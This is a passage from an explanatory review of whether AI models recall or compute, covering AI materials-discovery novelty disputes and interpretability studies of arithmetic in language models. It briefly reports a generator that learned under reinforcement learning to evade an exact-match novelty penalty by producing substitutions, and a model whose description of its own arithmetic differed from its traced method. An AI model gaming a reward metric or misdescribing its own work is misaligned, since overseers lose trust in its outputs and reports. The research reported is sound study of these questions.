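| Retrain without a protein's family | Similar internal activity and accuracy | Family features disappear and accuracy falls |

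Retraining would be the most informative because it would rule out differences in difficulty, but for ESMFold it would mean removing the family from the training data of both the language model and the trunk.

Hairpins occur throughout the training data, so even a distant protein would not test the model on a new shape. Researchers could avoid this problem by repeating Lu and colleagues' charge steering in one of the OpenFold networks trained only on helical proteins. If opposite charges still pulled two helices into a hairpin, the network could not have learned that response from hairpins in its structural training data. If they did not, the effect in ordinary folding models would look more like a learned association between charge patterns and shapes from their training data.

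## Were the materials that AI discovered new?

A protein-folding model predicts the structure of a protein that a researcher has chosen, but a materials-discovery model often proposes the material too. When the proposed crystal seems never to have been made, there is no measurement to compare it with, so researchers who suspect lookup have to check whether it is really a known compound.

Most of this work concerns inorganic crystals, solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. A search usually has four steps:

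1. Software proposes a crystal, either by swapping elements in a known one or by sampling from a model trained on known ones.
2. A neural network estimates how stable the crystal is, and a slower quantum-mechanical calculation called density functional theory (DFT) checks the promising candidates.
3. Software discards candidates that match known entries.
4. A laboratory tries to make some of the rest.

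A crystal counts as stable if it cannot lower its energy by splitting into other compounds. Suppose the elements A and B have an energy of 0 and their only known compound, AB, is at −100 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). A candidate A₃B could split into AB and two atoms of A, which together average −50 meV per atom. A₃B is therefore stable by 10 meV if its energy is −60, and unstable by 10 if its energy is −40. The lowest energies available at every composition form the *convex hull*, and stable compounds lie on it. If someone later finds A₂B at −90, the best split of A₃B averages −67.5, and the candidate at −60 is no longer stable.

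"New" can mean several things, and each needs a different check.

| Sense of "new" | Comparison needed | How a known compound can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the training set | The model's training data | The training set has it with slightly different atomic positions or symmetry |
| Absent from all databases | Every database and, ideally, the literature | It appears only in an old paper, or under a different formula |
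| A new structure type | Known arrangements of atoms, whatever the elements | Software has put similar elements on separate sites, which changes the symmetry |
| Made for the first time | A measurement on a sample, plus a literature search | Another known compound gives nearly the same measurement |

Potassium chloride, for instance, has the same structure type as table salt, so the chemist who first made it produced a new compound but not a new structure type.

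### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

The largest claim came from Google DeepMind's GNoME system. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) started with networks trained on about 69,000 crystals from a public database, the Materials Project. They generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by replacing some or all of the atoms of one element in a known crystal. They used the networks to pick out candidates that looked stable, checked these with DFT, and used the results as training data for the next round. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the networks selected were stable according to DFT, up from less than 6%.

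The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to earlier databases. Many competed with each other, as A₂B and A₃B do above, and 381,000 remained on the updated hull. Merchant and colleagues called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity." Merchant and Cubuk titled the company's public announcement *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023), referring to the larger number.

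GNoME's main test of novelty was chemical composition. Its substitution step rejected any formula already in the Materials Project or a second database, so the remaining formulas were new relative to those databases. But a material with a new formula can still have a known structure. Merchant and colleagues also compared the arrangements of atoms and counted more than 45,500 new structure types, while the Materials Project had 8,000. Experimenters had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that some of the predictions are right but also means that chemists found those 736 without GNoME's help.

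In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined ten random entries from GNoME's list of stable structures. For each, they found a known crystal with essentially the same structure, usually one with higher symmetry. They also looked through 250 entries in a smaller showcase database. One of these, TbSmF₃₀, breaks the usual rules of chemical bonding and contains loose fluorine molecules. More than 18,000 entries in the full list contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts. Cheetham and Seshadri had yet to find a strikingly new compound, though they expected the list to contain some. They considered the compositions credible and the general approach sound.

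Ten entries are too small a sample to refute the count of new structure types by themselves. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with as much as a quarter of the list having no known match. If each of the 45,500 new structure types accounted for one entry, they would make up 12% of the list, and ten random draws would miss all of them 28% of the time. The way the calculations treat mixed elements is a stronger reason to doubt the count.

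### How disorder makes a known compound look new

In many real crystals, two similar elements share the same sites at random, but a standard DFT calculation has to assign one element to each site. It also describes the crystal at absolute zero, so it leaves out the entropy that favors random mixing at furnace temperatures.

GNoME's list includes TbSmSeO₂, with terbium and samarium on separate sites. The two ions have the same charge and almost the same radius (0.92 and 0.96 Å), so Cheetham and Seshadri are confident that they would mix. The mixed crystal would have the structure of La₂SeO₂, a known compound:

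| | GNoME's TbSmSeO₂ | Known La₂SeO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Metal sites | Terbium on one, samarium on the other | Lanthanum on both |
| Edges of the repeating unit | 3.91 and 6.92 Å | 4.09 and 7.16 Å |
| Center of symmetry | No | Yes |

A program that compares the two records a new compound with a new arrangement because the elements and symmetry differ, but a chemist recognizes a familiar structure containing a mixture of rare earths.

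Heat strongly favors mixing. When two elements fill a set of sites at random in equal numbers, the free energy falls by kT ln 2 per site, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,300 K this is 78 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom averaged over all the atoms in TbSmSeO₂. The ordered version would be stable at that temperature only if its energy were more than 31 meV per atom below that of the mixed version, which is unlikely for two elements as similar as terbium and samarium.

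The effect is visible across the whole list. The four most common symmetry groups among GNoME's stable structures all lack a center of symmetry and together account for about 34% of entries. Among the 24 most common groups in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of experimental structures, only one lacks a center, and it accounts for about 1%.

Ordering is sometimes real. In double perovskites, two different metals alternate on sites that a single metal fills in the parent compound. Merchant and colleagues designed their method of partial substitution to find such crystals, and they attribute 232,477 of the 381,000 structures to it. The method is reasonable when the two elements differ enough to occupy separate sites, but when they are as similar as terbium and samarium, it produces structures that only appear new.

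### The A-Lab and its correction

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software then identifies which crystals could have produced the scattering pattern. The original article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reported in its abstract that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

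*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the results and concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions of the ordered compounds the A-Lab had set out to make.

The team replied in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science." They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They also reexamined the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. The original article's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials."

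The 36 confirmed compounds do not contradict Leeman and colleagues' findings, because the two teams were answering different questions. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a target as made if either an ordered or a partly disordered version forms, so a known disordered compound counts as a success. The A-Lab could therefore have made its target in 36 cases without making many compounds for the first time.

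Known compounds got through the team's screening. The team started with Materials Project entries that had no counterpart in the ICSD, then removed every composition found in a handbook or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Even so, the corrected article acknowledges earlier experimental reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the 57 remaining targets.

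The A-Lab also relied on a form of lookup to choose its recipes. A model searched published recipes for compounds similar to the target and reused their starting ingredients. These recipes produced 30 of the 36 successes, and they worked more often when the known compound was very similar to the target. The other six needed a search method that used computed reaction energies and the results of failed attempts. Chemists trying to make a compound often want a good analogy, and the recipe itself doesn't need to be original.

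### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

MatterGen, a diffusion model from Microsoft, generates crystals directly instead of editing known ones, and users can ask for a particular property. In 2025, its developers reported making one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆, in a laboratory. Mikkel Juelsholt then reported that the compound was already known and was in MatterGen's training data. *Transport Novelty Distance* (Hagemann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) mentions the dispute as a reason to judge novelty and quality together.

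If Juelsholt is right, TaCr₂O₆ was already in the training set, so it was not new even in the weakest sense. Successful synthesis shows that a proposed compound is physically realistic, but it doesn't show that the compound is new, because a copy of a real compound would easily pass the same test. However, one example is not enough to estimate how often a generator returns compounds it was trained on.

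### How many generated crystals are substitutions?

Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, measured this with what amounts to a retrieval baseline for crystals. They took 10,000 crystals from each of five generators, all trained on the same dataset (MP20). They kept those that were chemically valid and no more than 100 meV per atom above the hull, a common allowance for compounds that might still be possible to make. They then sorted each crystal as follows:

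1. If it matches a training crystal, it is a duplicate.
2. If not, the program finds training crystals with a similar shape or symmetry and selects up to six whose elements are chemically closest.
3. It swaps in the generated crystal's elements and lets the atoms settle into a nearby low-energy arrangement.
4. If the result matches the generated crystal, the crystal counts as substituted. Otherwise it is unmatched.

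| Source of crystals | Unmatched | Substituted | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 18.9% | 60.6% | 20.5% |
| WyckoffTransformer | 13.7% | 59.7% | 26.6% |
| Chemeleon2 | 11.4% | 80.3% | 8.3% |
| Crystalite | 9.9% | 60.5% | 29.6% |
| DiffCSP++ | 8.3% | 63.0% | 28.7% |
| Withheld test crystals | 6.2% | 88.4% | 5.4% |

The usual novelty check only screens out duplicates, so 79.5% of these MatterGen crystals would pass as new. Only 18.9% could not have been produced by a simple substitution.

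The withheld crystals in the last row provide a baseline. They came from the same database as the training set, and substitution could reproduce an even larger share of them than of the generated crystals. Chemists have long found compounds by swapping elements in known structures, so a model that learned to imitate their discoveries would do much the same. However, four of the five generators had a higher rate of outright duplicates than the withheld crystals.

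A match also shows only that a simple method could have reached the same crystal, not that the generator used substitution. To find out which training crystals a generator depends on, researchers would have to retrain it without the matching crystal and its close relatives.

#### Copying where examples are scarce

The results depended strongly on symmetry. All of MatterGen's cubic crystals had a match, as did 99% of its tetragonal and hexagonal ones. Other cubic arrangements were possible, since the training set covers only 4.76% of those that symmetry allows for crystals of this size. Many of the rest may be physically unrealistic, but the ICSD contains some of them.

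Negishi and Walsh then placed the crystals on a map of structural similarity. Duplicates were most common where training examples were sparse, while unmatched crystals were most common where training examples were dense. They suggest that the models memorize isolated examples but learn typical local arrangements where examples are plentiful. For example, several unmatched oxides connect familiar clusters of metal and oxygen into an unfamiliar overall structure, which looks like recombination.

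Some unmatched crystals are less original than they sound. One is a training crystal with a nickel atom removed, and another is two training crystals stacked together. Older search programs that add, delete and combine pieces of crystals could probably have found both.

#### Simple methods as competitors

Nathan Szymanski and Christopher Bartel, who both worked on the A-Lab, compared generators with substitution, which swaps ions in known compounds, in their 2025 paper *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*. Substitution was better at producing new stable materials, although many of these closely resembled known ones, while generators were better at proposing new structural frameworks. This fits Negishi and Walsh's results: a generator adds the most when the aim is an unfamiliar arrangement of atoms, and much less when a new combination of elements is enough.

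Generators may also save time, which neither the share of duplicates nor the share of substitutions measures. *MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) gave search methods a budget of 50 energy evaluations to find new stable or nearly stable alloys of three to five elements. When candidates were picked at random, a generator called Chemeleon reached a given number of discoveries 1.7 times as fast as random structures did. The fastest combination, which also ranked candidates with a learned energy model, was 6.4 times as fast. Both speedups are relative to random search, which is much easier to beat than substitution.

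### GNoME's proposals and the experimental record

Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, compared 5,000 publicly released GNoME structures with experimental compounds recorded in the ICSD since 1980. Their copy of the database ends in 2015, so the comparison measures how closely the structures resemble earlier compounds but can't show whether chemists later made the proposed materials.

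| What a GNoME structure shares with an experimental compound | Share of structures |
|---|---|
| The exact formula | 0.0% |
| The set of elements | 3.6% |
| The pattern of proportions, ignoring which elements they are | 76.8% |

Most of the proposals therefore put unfamiliar combinations of elements into familiar proportions, as one would expect from a search based on substitution. The zero is partly due to GNoME rejecting formulas already in its reference databases. The 5,000 structures are a curated selection from about 380,000, and the rule for choosing them is not fully public, so the percentages may not hold for GNoME's output as a whole.

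Nguyen and colleagues' structural comparison is more favorable to GNoME's novelty than Cheetham and Seshadri's. They grouped experimental crystals into clusters of similar structures, using only entries up to 2010. Of the experimental compounds published later, 60.6% fell inside an existing cluster, compared with 36.4% of GNoME's structures. But a structure outside the clusters is not necessarily a new type, because about 40% of the later experimental compounds were outside them too. Of the purely theoretical entries in the Materials Project, many of which come from older computational searches, 35.8% fell inside a cluster. This is almost the same rate as GNoME's, so its proposals departed from experimental chemistry about as much as earlier calculations had.

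The same study shows that chemists rarely find new structural families. The share of ICSD entries that started a new cluster fell from 40.2% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s.

### A novelty score and its blind spots

Hagemann and colleagues' Transport Novelty Distance tries to capture novelty and quality in one number. A neural network turns each crystal into a list of 32 numbers. Its training makes the lists similar for shifted, rotated or enlarged copies of one crystal and different for different crystals. A program then pairs generated crystals with training crystals so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The score is the average penalty over all pairs, where a pair at distance d has

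penalty = M(τ − d) if d is below τ, and d − τ otherwise

The threshold τ marks where copying begins, and M sets how heavily copying is penalized. Lower scores are better. With τ = 1 and M = 5, an exact copy (d = 0) gets a penalty of 5, a badly distorted crystal (d = 4) gets 3, and a crystal at d = 1 gets none.

The score detects exact copies well. As Hagemann and colleagues replaced more of a set of withheld crystals with training crystals, the score rose almost linearly. But a copy altered just enough to reach the threshold gets a perfect score. They suspect that this helped ADiT, which came first in their ranking and may memorize crystals without reproducing them exactly.

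The score's penalty for copying was negligible on a set of crystals made by swapping one element in known ones, because the network treats such crystals as new materials. Most of the crystals that Negishi and Walsh classified as substituted would presumably avoid the penalty too. The score also doesn't account for stability or disorder, so TbSmSeO₂ would probably count as new. As with novelty scores for proteins, the result can depend on the choice of measure.

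### Why novelty and stability pull against each other

A crystal that closely resembles a known stable one is more likely to be stable, so a generator can score well on stability by producing crystals similar to those in its training data. It can also score well on novelty by producing unstable ones. To guard against both, developers often report the share of crystals that are nearly stable, differ from the rest of the batch and are absent from the training set.

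Park and Walsh (2025), in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Chemeleon2 with rewards for these qualities. Its combined share rose from 15.9% to 61.3%, compared with 41.0% for MatterGen. Despite the trade-off between novelty and stability, both ended high, with 97.5% of the crystals absent from the training set and 72.1% nearly stable.

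A model can also pass a novelty check without finding much that is new. When Park and Walsh left out a separate reward for diversity, Chemeleon2 converged on nearly identical compositions. Small changes to the atomic positions and the repeating unit were enough for each crystal to count as new.

Even with the diversity reward, many of its crystals combined several similar metals in familiar arrangements. One contains terbium, holmium, erbium and thulium, the kind of mixture that Cheetham and Seshadri expect to be disordered. Park and Walsh acknowledge that disorder could affect such compounds. Negishi and Walsh's table also shows that Chemeleon2, tested after reinforcement learning, had the fewest duplicates of the five generators but the most substitutions, with an unremarkable share of unmatched crystals. Because the reward penalized exact matches but not substitutions, the model evidently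 learned to avoid exact matches and mostly produced substitutions instead.

### Do stability predictions hold up on unfamiliar chemistry?

GNoME provides some evidence that its networks can generalize beyond the crystals they were trained on. Networks trained on crystals with up to four elements made useful predictions for crystals with five or more. With more training data, their errors also shrank on structures from a random search, which were quite different from the training crystals made by element substitution. Merchant and colleagues kept all crystals with the same formula on one side of their main test split, which is stricter than a random split. But a test formula could still differ from a training formula only by the swap of one element for a similar one. Withholding every crystal that contains a particular element, or every crystal of one structure type, would be a harder test.

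GNoME's networks receive each element as an arbitrary symbol, much as the modular addition networks received numbers. They have to learn from examples that zirconium behaves like hafnium, and they would have no learned representation of an element missing from training. None of these materials studies examined a network's internals to see whether it computes stability from something like ion sizes and bond strengths or averages over similar crystals. Activation patching, which replaces one internal representation with another, could help distinguish the two. If a network has learned general properties of the elements, replacing its representation of zirconium with that of hafnium should change the predicted energy by about the right amount, even in structure types for which the training data had no examples with hafnium.

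Malik and colleagues found that learned energy models became less helpful as the number of elements grew. In the larger search spaces, a method's ability to change its plan in response to earlier results mattered more.

DFT calculated the energy of every structure on GNoME's final list, which limits how much the networks' memory could affect the list. DFT solves approximate equations for the electrons rather than looking up similar crystals. The search would miss an unfamiliar crystal that a network wrongly rejected, but a network's mistaken approval would not be enough to put a crystal on the list.

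DFT also makes errors. When Merchant and colleagues repeated calculations with a more accurate version of DFT, 86.8% of the four-element crystals they tested remained stable. One such error affected the A-Lab's work on La₅Mn₅O₁₆, which had appeared stable in the calculations. Every attempt to make it produced LaMnO₃ instead, a compound that chemists make routinely but that DFT places 120 meV per atom above the hull. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would not have appeared stable. Across the 57 targets, Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relation between a compound's computed stability and whether the A-Lab could make it, although every target had already passed a stability filter.

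## Do language models calculate or recall?

Several teams have looked inside language models doing arithmetic, which the materials researchers did not do with their networks. Language models learn by predicting the next *token* (a word, part of a word or short number) in enormous amounts of text. The text includes sums, worked solutions and published test problems, so a model could calculate an answer or remember it. For small sums, accuracy alone can't show which it did, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100 and a large training set may well contain all of them.

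### How one model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They split its activations into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and worked out how the features affected one another. They found two parallel paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

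Each path contains a small lookup table. The table of last digits needs only 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits, to give the last digit of all 10,000 sums. The size estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 picks out 95. The estimate also accounts for the carried 1. An estimate of 88 would lead to 85, the nearest number ending in 5, so one would expect this method's mistakes to be off by exactly ten.

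As in the modular addition networks, a general procedure uses a few stored entries, and the model doesn't need to have seen 36 + 59 to compute the sum.

The same 6-and-9 feature is active in text that contains no written sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. The year is 36 added to 1959, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A memorized answer to "36 + 59" would not explain why changing this feature also changes the year predicted in a citation.

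When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The trace showed a different method, so a model's description of its own arithmetic is weak evidence of the method it used.

### Many narrow rules or one helix?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had earlier argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each favor some answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and 158 gets the highest total.

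In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for the model to get most sums right. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to recognizable rules. Accuracy was 95% before any neurons were switched off. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The researchers concluded that the model neither follows a robust algorithm nor memorizes whole sums.

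Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in the same kinds of models. They described the activations for a number a as a *helix*, a combination of one straight line and several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

To add two numbers, the model combines their positions on each circle, as in the Clock account of modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles work out as follows:

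| Period T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it implies about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

Even an imprecise reading of the last row gives the rough size, and the period of 10 gives the last digit. A helix could therefore supply both paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

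To test whether the model GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its real activations for one number with the nearest point on a fitted helix. They measured how strongly this shifted the model toward the right sum. The helix scored 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with the same number of components. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including whole-number division, so it probably isn't the full representation of a number.

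The rules and the helix may partly describe the same thing. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into clusters, each computing the sum for one period. A neuron in the period-2 cluster, viewed alone, would look like a rule about odd and even answers. But this doesn't explain everything Nikankin and colleagues found. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, which suggests that the operations share less than they would if one procedure handled all of them.

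Feucht and colleagues also showed that the model uses the 28 neurons for more than written sums. When someone asks which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Patching activations from the month question into an unrelated sum tended to make the model output 14. Patching activations from 6 + 8 into a month question made it answer February. The model also uses these neurons for questions about weekdays and hours.

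The model sometimes added correctly even when its final answer was wrong. For month questions that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching recovered the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of attempts. In those cases, the model had failed to turn the sum into a month, which a test of its answers alone would have counted as bad arithmetic.

These findings don't show that the models could add numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read single digits might behave differently from theirs, which read numbers up to several hundred as single tokens, making the digit-by-digit method taught in school hard to apply. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication forms an explicit representation of the carry when the numbers have a suitable format. It attributes the heuristics in large models to training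 data that never required them to learn a systematic carry.

### Memorizing a wrong sum while still adding

A model can also add correctly internally while it outputs a memorized wrong answer. *Reason to Rote* trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. Every digit of each wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true one, so an ordinary addition error could not produce it.

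The transformer first learned to add. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabeled problems, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. At about step 5,000, it began to memorize the wrong answers. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still added unseen numbers almost perfectly.

The researchers then checked which first digit of the answer each layer favored. For the mislabeled problems, the next-to-last layer favored the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So the transformer had begun to compute the true sum before replacing it with the memorized answer.

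One training example gave the sum of 3536 and 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before memorization, one neuron was strongly active for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. Afterward, its pattern was almost the same, but its activation for this problem had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped produce the wrong answer. When the researchers restored neuron activations from before memorization, most of the memorized errors disappeared, and accuracy on new sums rose to 100%.

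The exceptions are therefore small adjustments to a shared calculation, which is why they barely disturb other sums. A second task suggests that the memories even depend on the shared calculation. The researchers trained a transformer on questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", again with some wrong answers. When they removed the mentor's identity from its activations, the transformer also became worse at recalling the wrong answers, even though it could have memorized each one from the question alone.

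These were small networks trained from scratch. Results were similar with 2% and 10% of the answers wrong, but the researchers expect generalization to fail eventually as that share grows.

### Are intermediate values copied, mixed or computed?

Many questions take more than one step, such as how many stickers someone has left after starting with 12, getting 5 more and then using 4. A model that calculates in that order computes 17 before 13, even if it never writes 17. If a probe can decode 17 from the activations, the model may have computed it. But the activations might instead contain only the 12 and the 5, with the probe estimating the sum from them.

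Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tests for this with *minimal pairs*, prompts that differ in a single token. If "gets 5 more" becomes "gives away 5," the intermediate value falls from 17 to 7, and the activations should change in different ways:

| What the activations contain | After the change |
|---|---|
| Copies of 12 and 5 | Both numbers are still there, and neither 17 nor 7 stands out beyond what the copies allow |
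| A general mixture of the two numbers | 17 and 7 remain about equally easy to read |
| A computed value | 7 becomes easier to read than 17 |

Merin's checks showed that ordinary probes can mislead whether they succeed or fail. At the last token of a prompt, a probe that compared ten versions of the same question could identify a digit copied from the question about 80–95% of the time, depending on the model. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, never exceeded 52%, even with 45,000 training questions, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a value is absent. Even a color word from an irrelevant sentence was detectable at the last token, so a successful probe may only be picking up the inputs.

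A model can also represent a value without using it. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city, without naming the country. Swapping in another country's pattern at the city's name changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the end of the prompt, a probe could still read the country 92–100% of the time in later layers, but swapping the pattern there did not change the answer.

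The arithmetic results were less clear. Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, had a weak trace of the unwritten intermediate value, and the trace still followed that value when the problems switched from addition to subtraction. The trace accounted for under 1% of the remaining variation in the activations, and Merin could not rule out that it was the final answer with the last number added back. Swapping the trace changed the answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random swap, so its role remains unresolved.

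Merin had Qwen2.5-7B solve two-step problems with single-digit numbers without writing any steps, then replaced its activations at all five positions between the first equation and the token before the answer. If the model had carried the first result forward on its own, the replacement should have changed the answer accordingly. The answer changed that way in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when Merin replaced the activations at one of the original numbers.

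Qwen2.5-7B therefore seems to combine the original numbers late, without passing on a separate intermediate result. Merin notes that a memorized table of three-number combinations would also explain this, which is plausible when each number has one digit. However, when the two problems had different final answers, the replacement produced the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs, so the model may weakly carry some of the answer forward.

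### What written steps contribute

Language models usually write out their steps for harder problems, which gives them a place to keep intermediate results, but the final answer may not depend on all those steps. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied three small models (one to three billion weights) on GSM8K, a public set of school word problems. The final answer matched the last number in the written reasoning 96–97% of the time, and at least 90% of the time even when that answer was wrong.

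Liu then edited the reasoning for problems that the models had solved. When Liu made the last number wrong but left the earlier steps correct, a small Qwen model's accuracy fell to 7.6%. Its accuracy was 39.9% when Liu cut the reasoning off before the answer appeared. The model could sometimes finish the calculation, but it usually copied a final number when one was present. Larger models, with seven to eight billion weights, rejected an inserted wrong number at least 70% of the time.

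The model is copying from text in its context, not recalling training data. It may still have done the arithmetic earlier, while writing the steps. Liu's experiments did not test this, because they supplied the steps and tested only how the model turned them into an answer.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for memorization in the reasoning steps themselves. They used OLMo 2, whose training text is public. For each token, they ranked the model's 20 most likely choices by probability and compared that ranking with how often each choice followed the same words in the training data. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical. They made similar comparisons with words in the question and in earlier steps.

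In one counting problem, the model wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times." The "5" scored 0.81 based on the words just before it and only 0.03 based on the question, which suggests that a familiar phrase influenced the answer more than the count did. Across the tasks, the words just before a wrong token were the strongest influence measured for up to 67% of wrong tokens.

The score is still a correlation, and a model that calculated every answer could also score highly because common continuations are often correct. Li and colleagues also report that accuracy on word problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when they made the inputs rarer, which they interpret as reliance on memorization. But their rare versions used longer numbers, decimals and base 2, which also make the calculations harder.

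Recall can be more accurate than written reasoning. When asked to capitalize well-known book titles, OLMo 2 got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 26.7% when it worked step by step.

### Changing the question or the rules

Researchers have also used counterfactual inputs to test for memorization. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025), models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and fell when the problems had extra clauses.

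Sun and colleagues examined one possible reason, distraction. They inserted irrelevant sentences into GSM8K problems, some with numbers and some without. A single sentence without numbers made little difference to most models. Sentences with numbers had a larger effect:

| Model | Original | One added sentence | Twice as many added sentences as original ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 93.9% |
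| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 84.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5% | 47.5% | 12.0% |

The two strongest models in the table lost little even with the most added text. The researchers took the sentences with numbers at random from other GSM8K problems, and a few could have changed the apparent question. On AIME 2025, a harder competition test, o3's score fell from 88.7% to 80.7%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to two or three of them.

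A more direct test changes the rules of arithmetic. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) applies nine such changes to calculations from GSM8K. If the rule adds 5 to every result, 123 + 10 equals 138 instead of 133. If the plus sign means multiplication, the answer is 1,230. If the rule reverses the digits of every number, the model must add 321 and 1 to get 322, then reverse that to get 223.

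The researchers generated five sets of 405 questions. They either stated the rule or left the model to work it out from examples:

| Model | Rule not stated, 8 examples | Rule not stated, 512 examples | Rule stated, no examples | Rule stated, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.3% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.8% | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |

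A model that ignored the rules and always gave the ordinary answer would be right on about 20% of the questions. All three models did much better, especially when the rule was stated. The two weaker models had more trouble discovering a rule than applying it.

O'Brien and colleagues also sorted the errors of Qwen2.5 72B. With more examples, the model usually gave the ordinary answer less often and made more failed attempts to follow the new rule. When the rule swapped or reversed digits, it often gave the ordinary answer even with 512 examples. Only the ordinary answers look like recall of normal arithmetic, because a failed attempt at the new rule may be a slip in a longer calculation.

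Training on altered rules did not produce a general skill at finding them. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on eight of the nine altered rules and tested it on the ninth. Its accuracy rose by 31.3 points when the held-out rule was to negate the answer but fell by 25.5 points when it was to swap two digits.

The scores for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are from 2025. Later models can prove research-level theorems, so neither table is evidence of a weakness in today's best models.

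### What can a drop in accuracy mean?

A model can fail on a changed problem for reasons other than memorization of the original. Several controls help to separate them:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Write new problems of the same style and difficulty | Accuracy is lower on the new problems |
| Distraction | Add irrelevant text with and without numbers | Accuracy falls, though the calculation is unchanged |
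| Harder arithmetic | Ask for the same calculations as bare sums | The model gets those wrong about as often |
| Failure to find a rule | State the rule | Accuracy recovers |
| Unfamiliar format | Put the same sum in digits and in words | Accuracy depends on the format |

Accuracy can drop sharply on harder arithmetic even when a model doesn't rely on memorized answers. A method that gets 98% of steps right would solve 94% of three-step problems but only 55% of thirty-step ones. Longer numbers also give more chances to miss a carry, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats missed carries as the main source of wrong digits in language models' sums.

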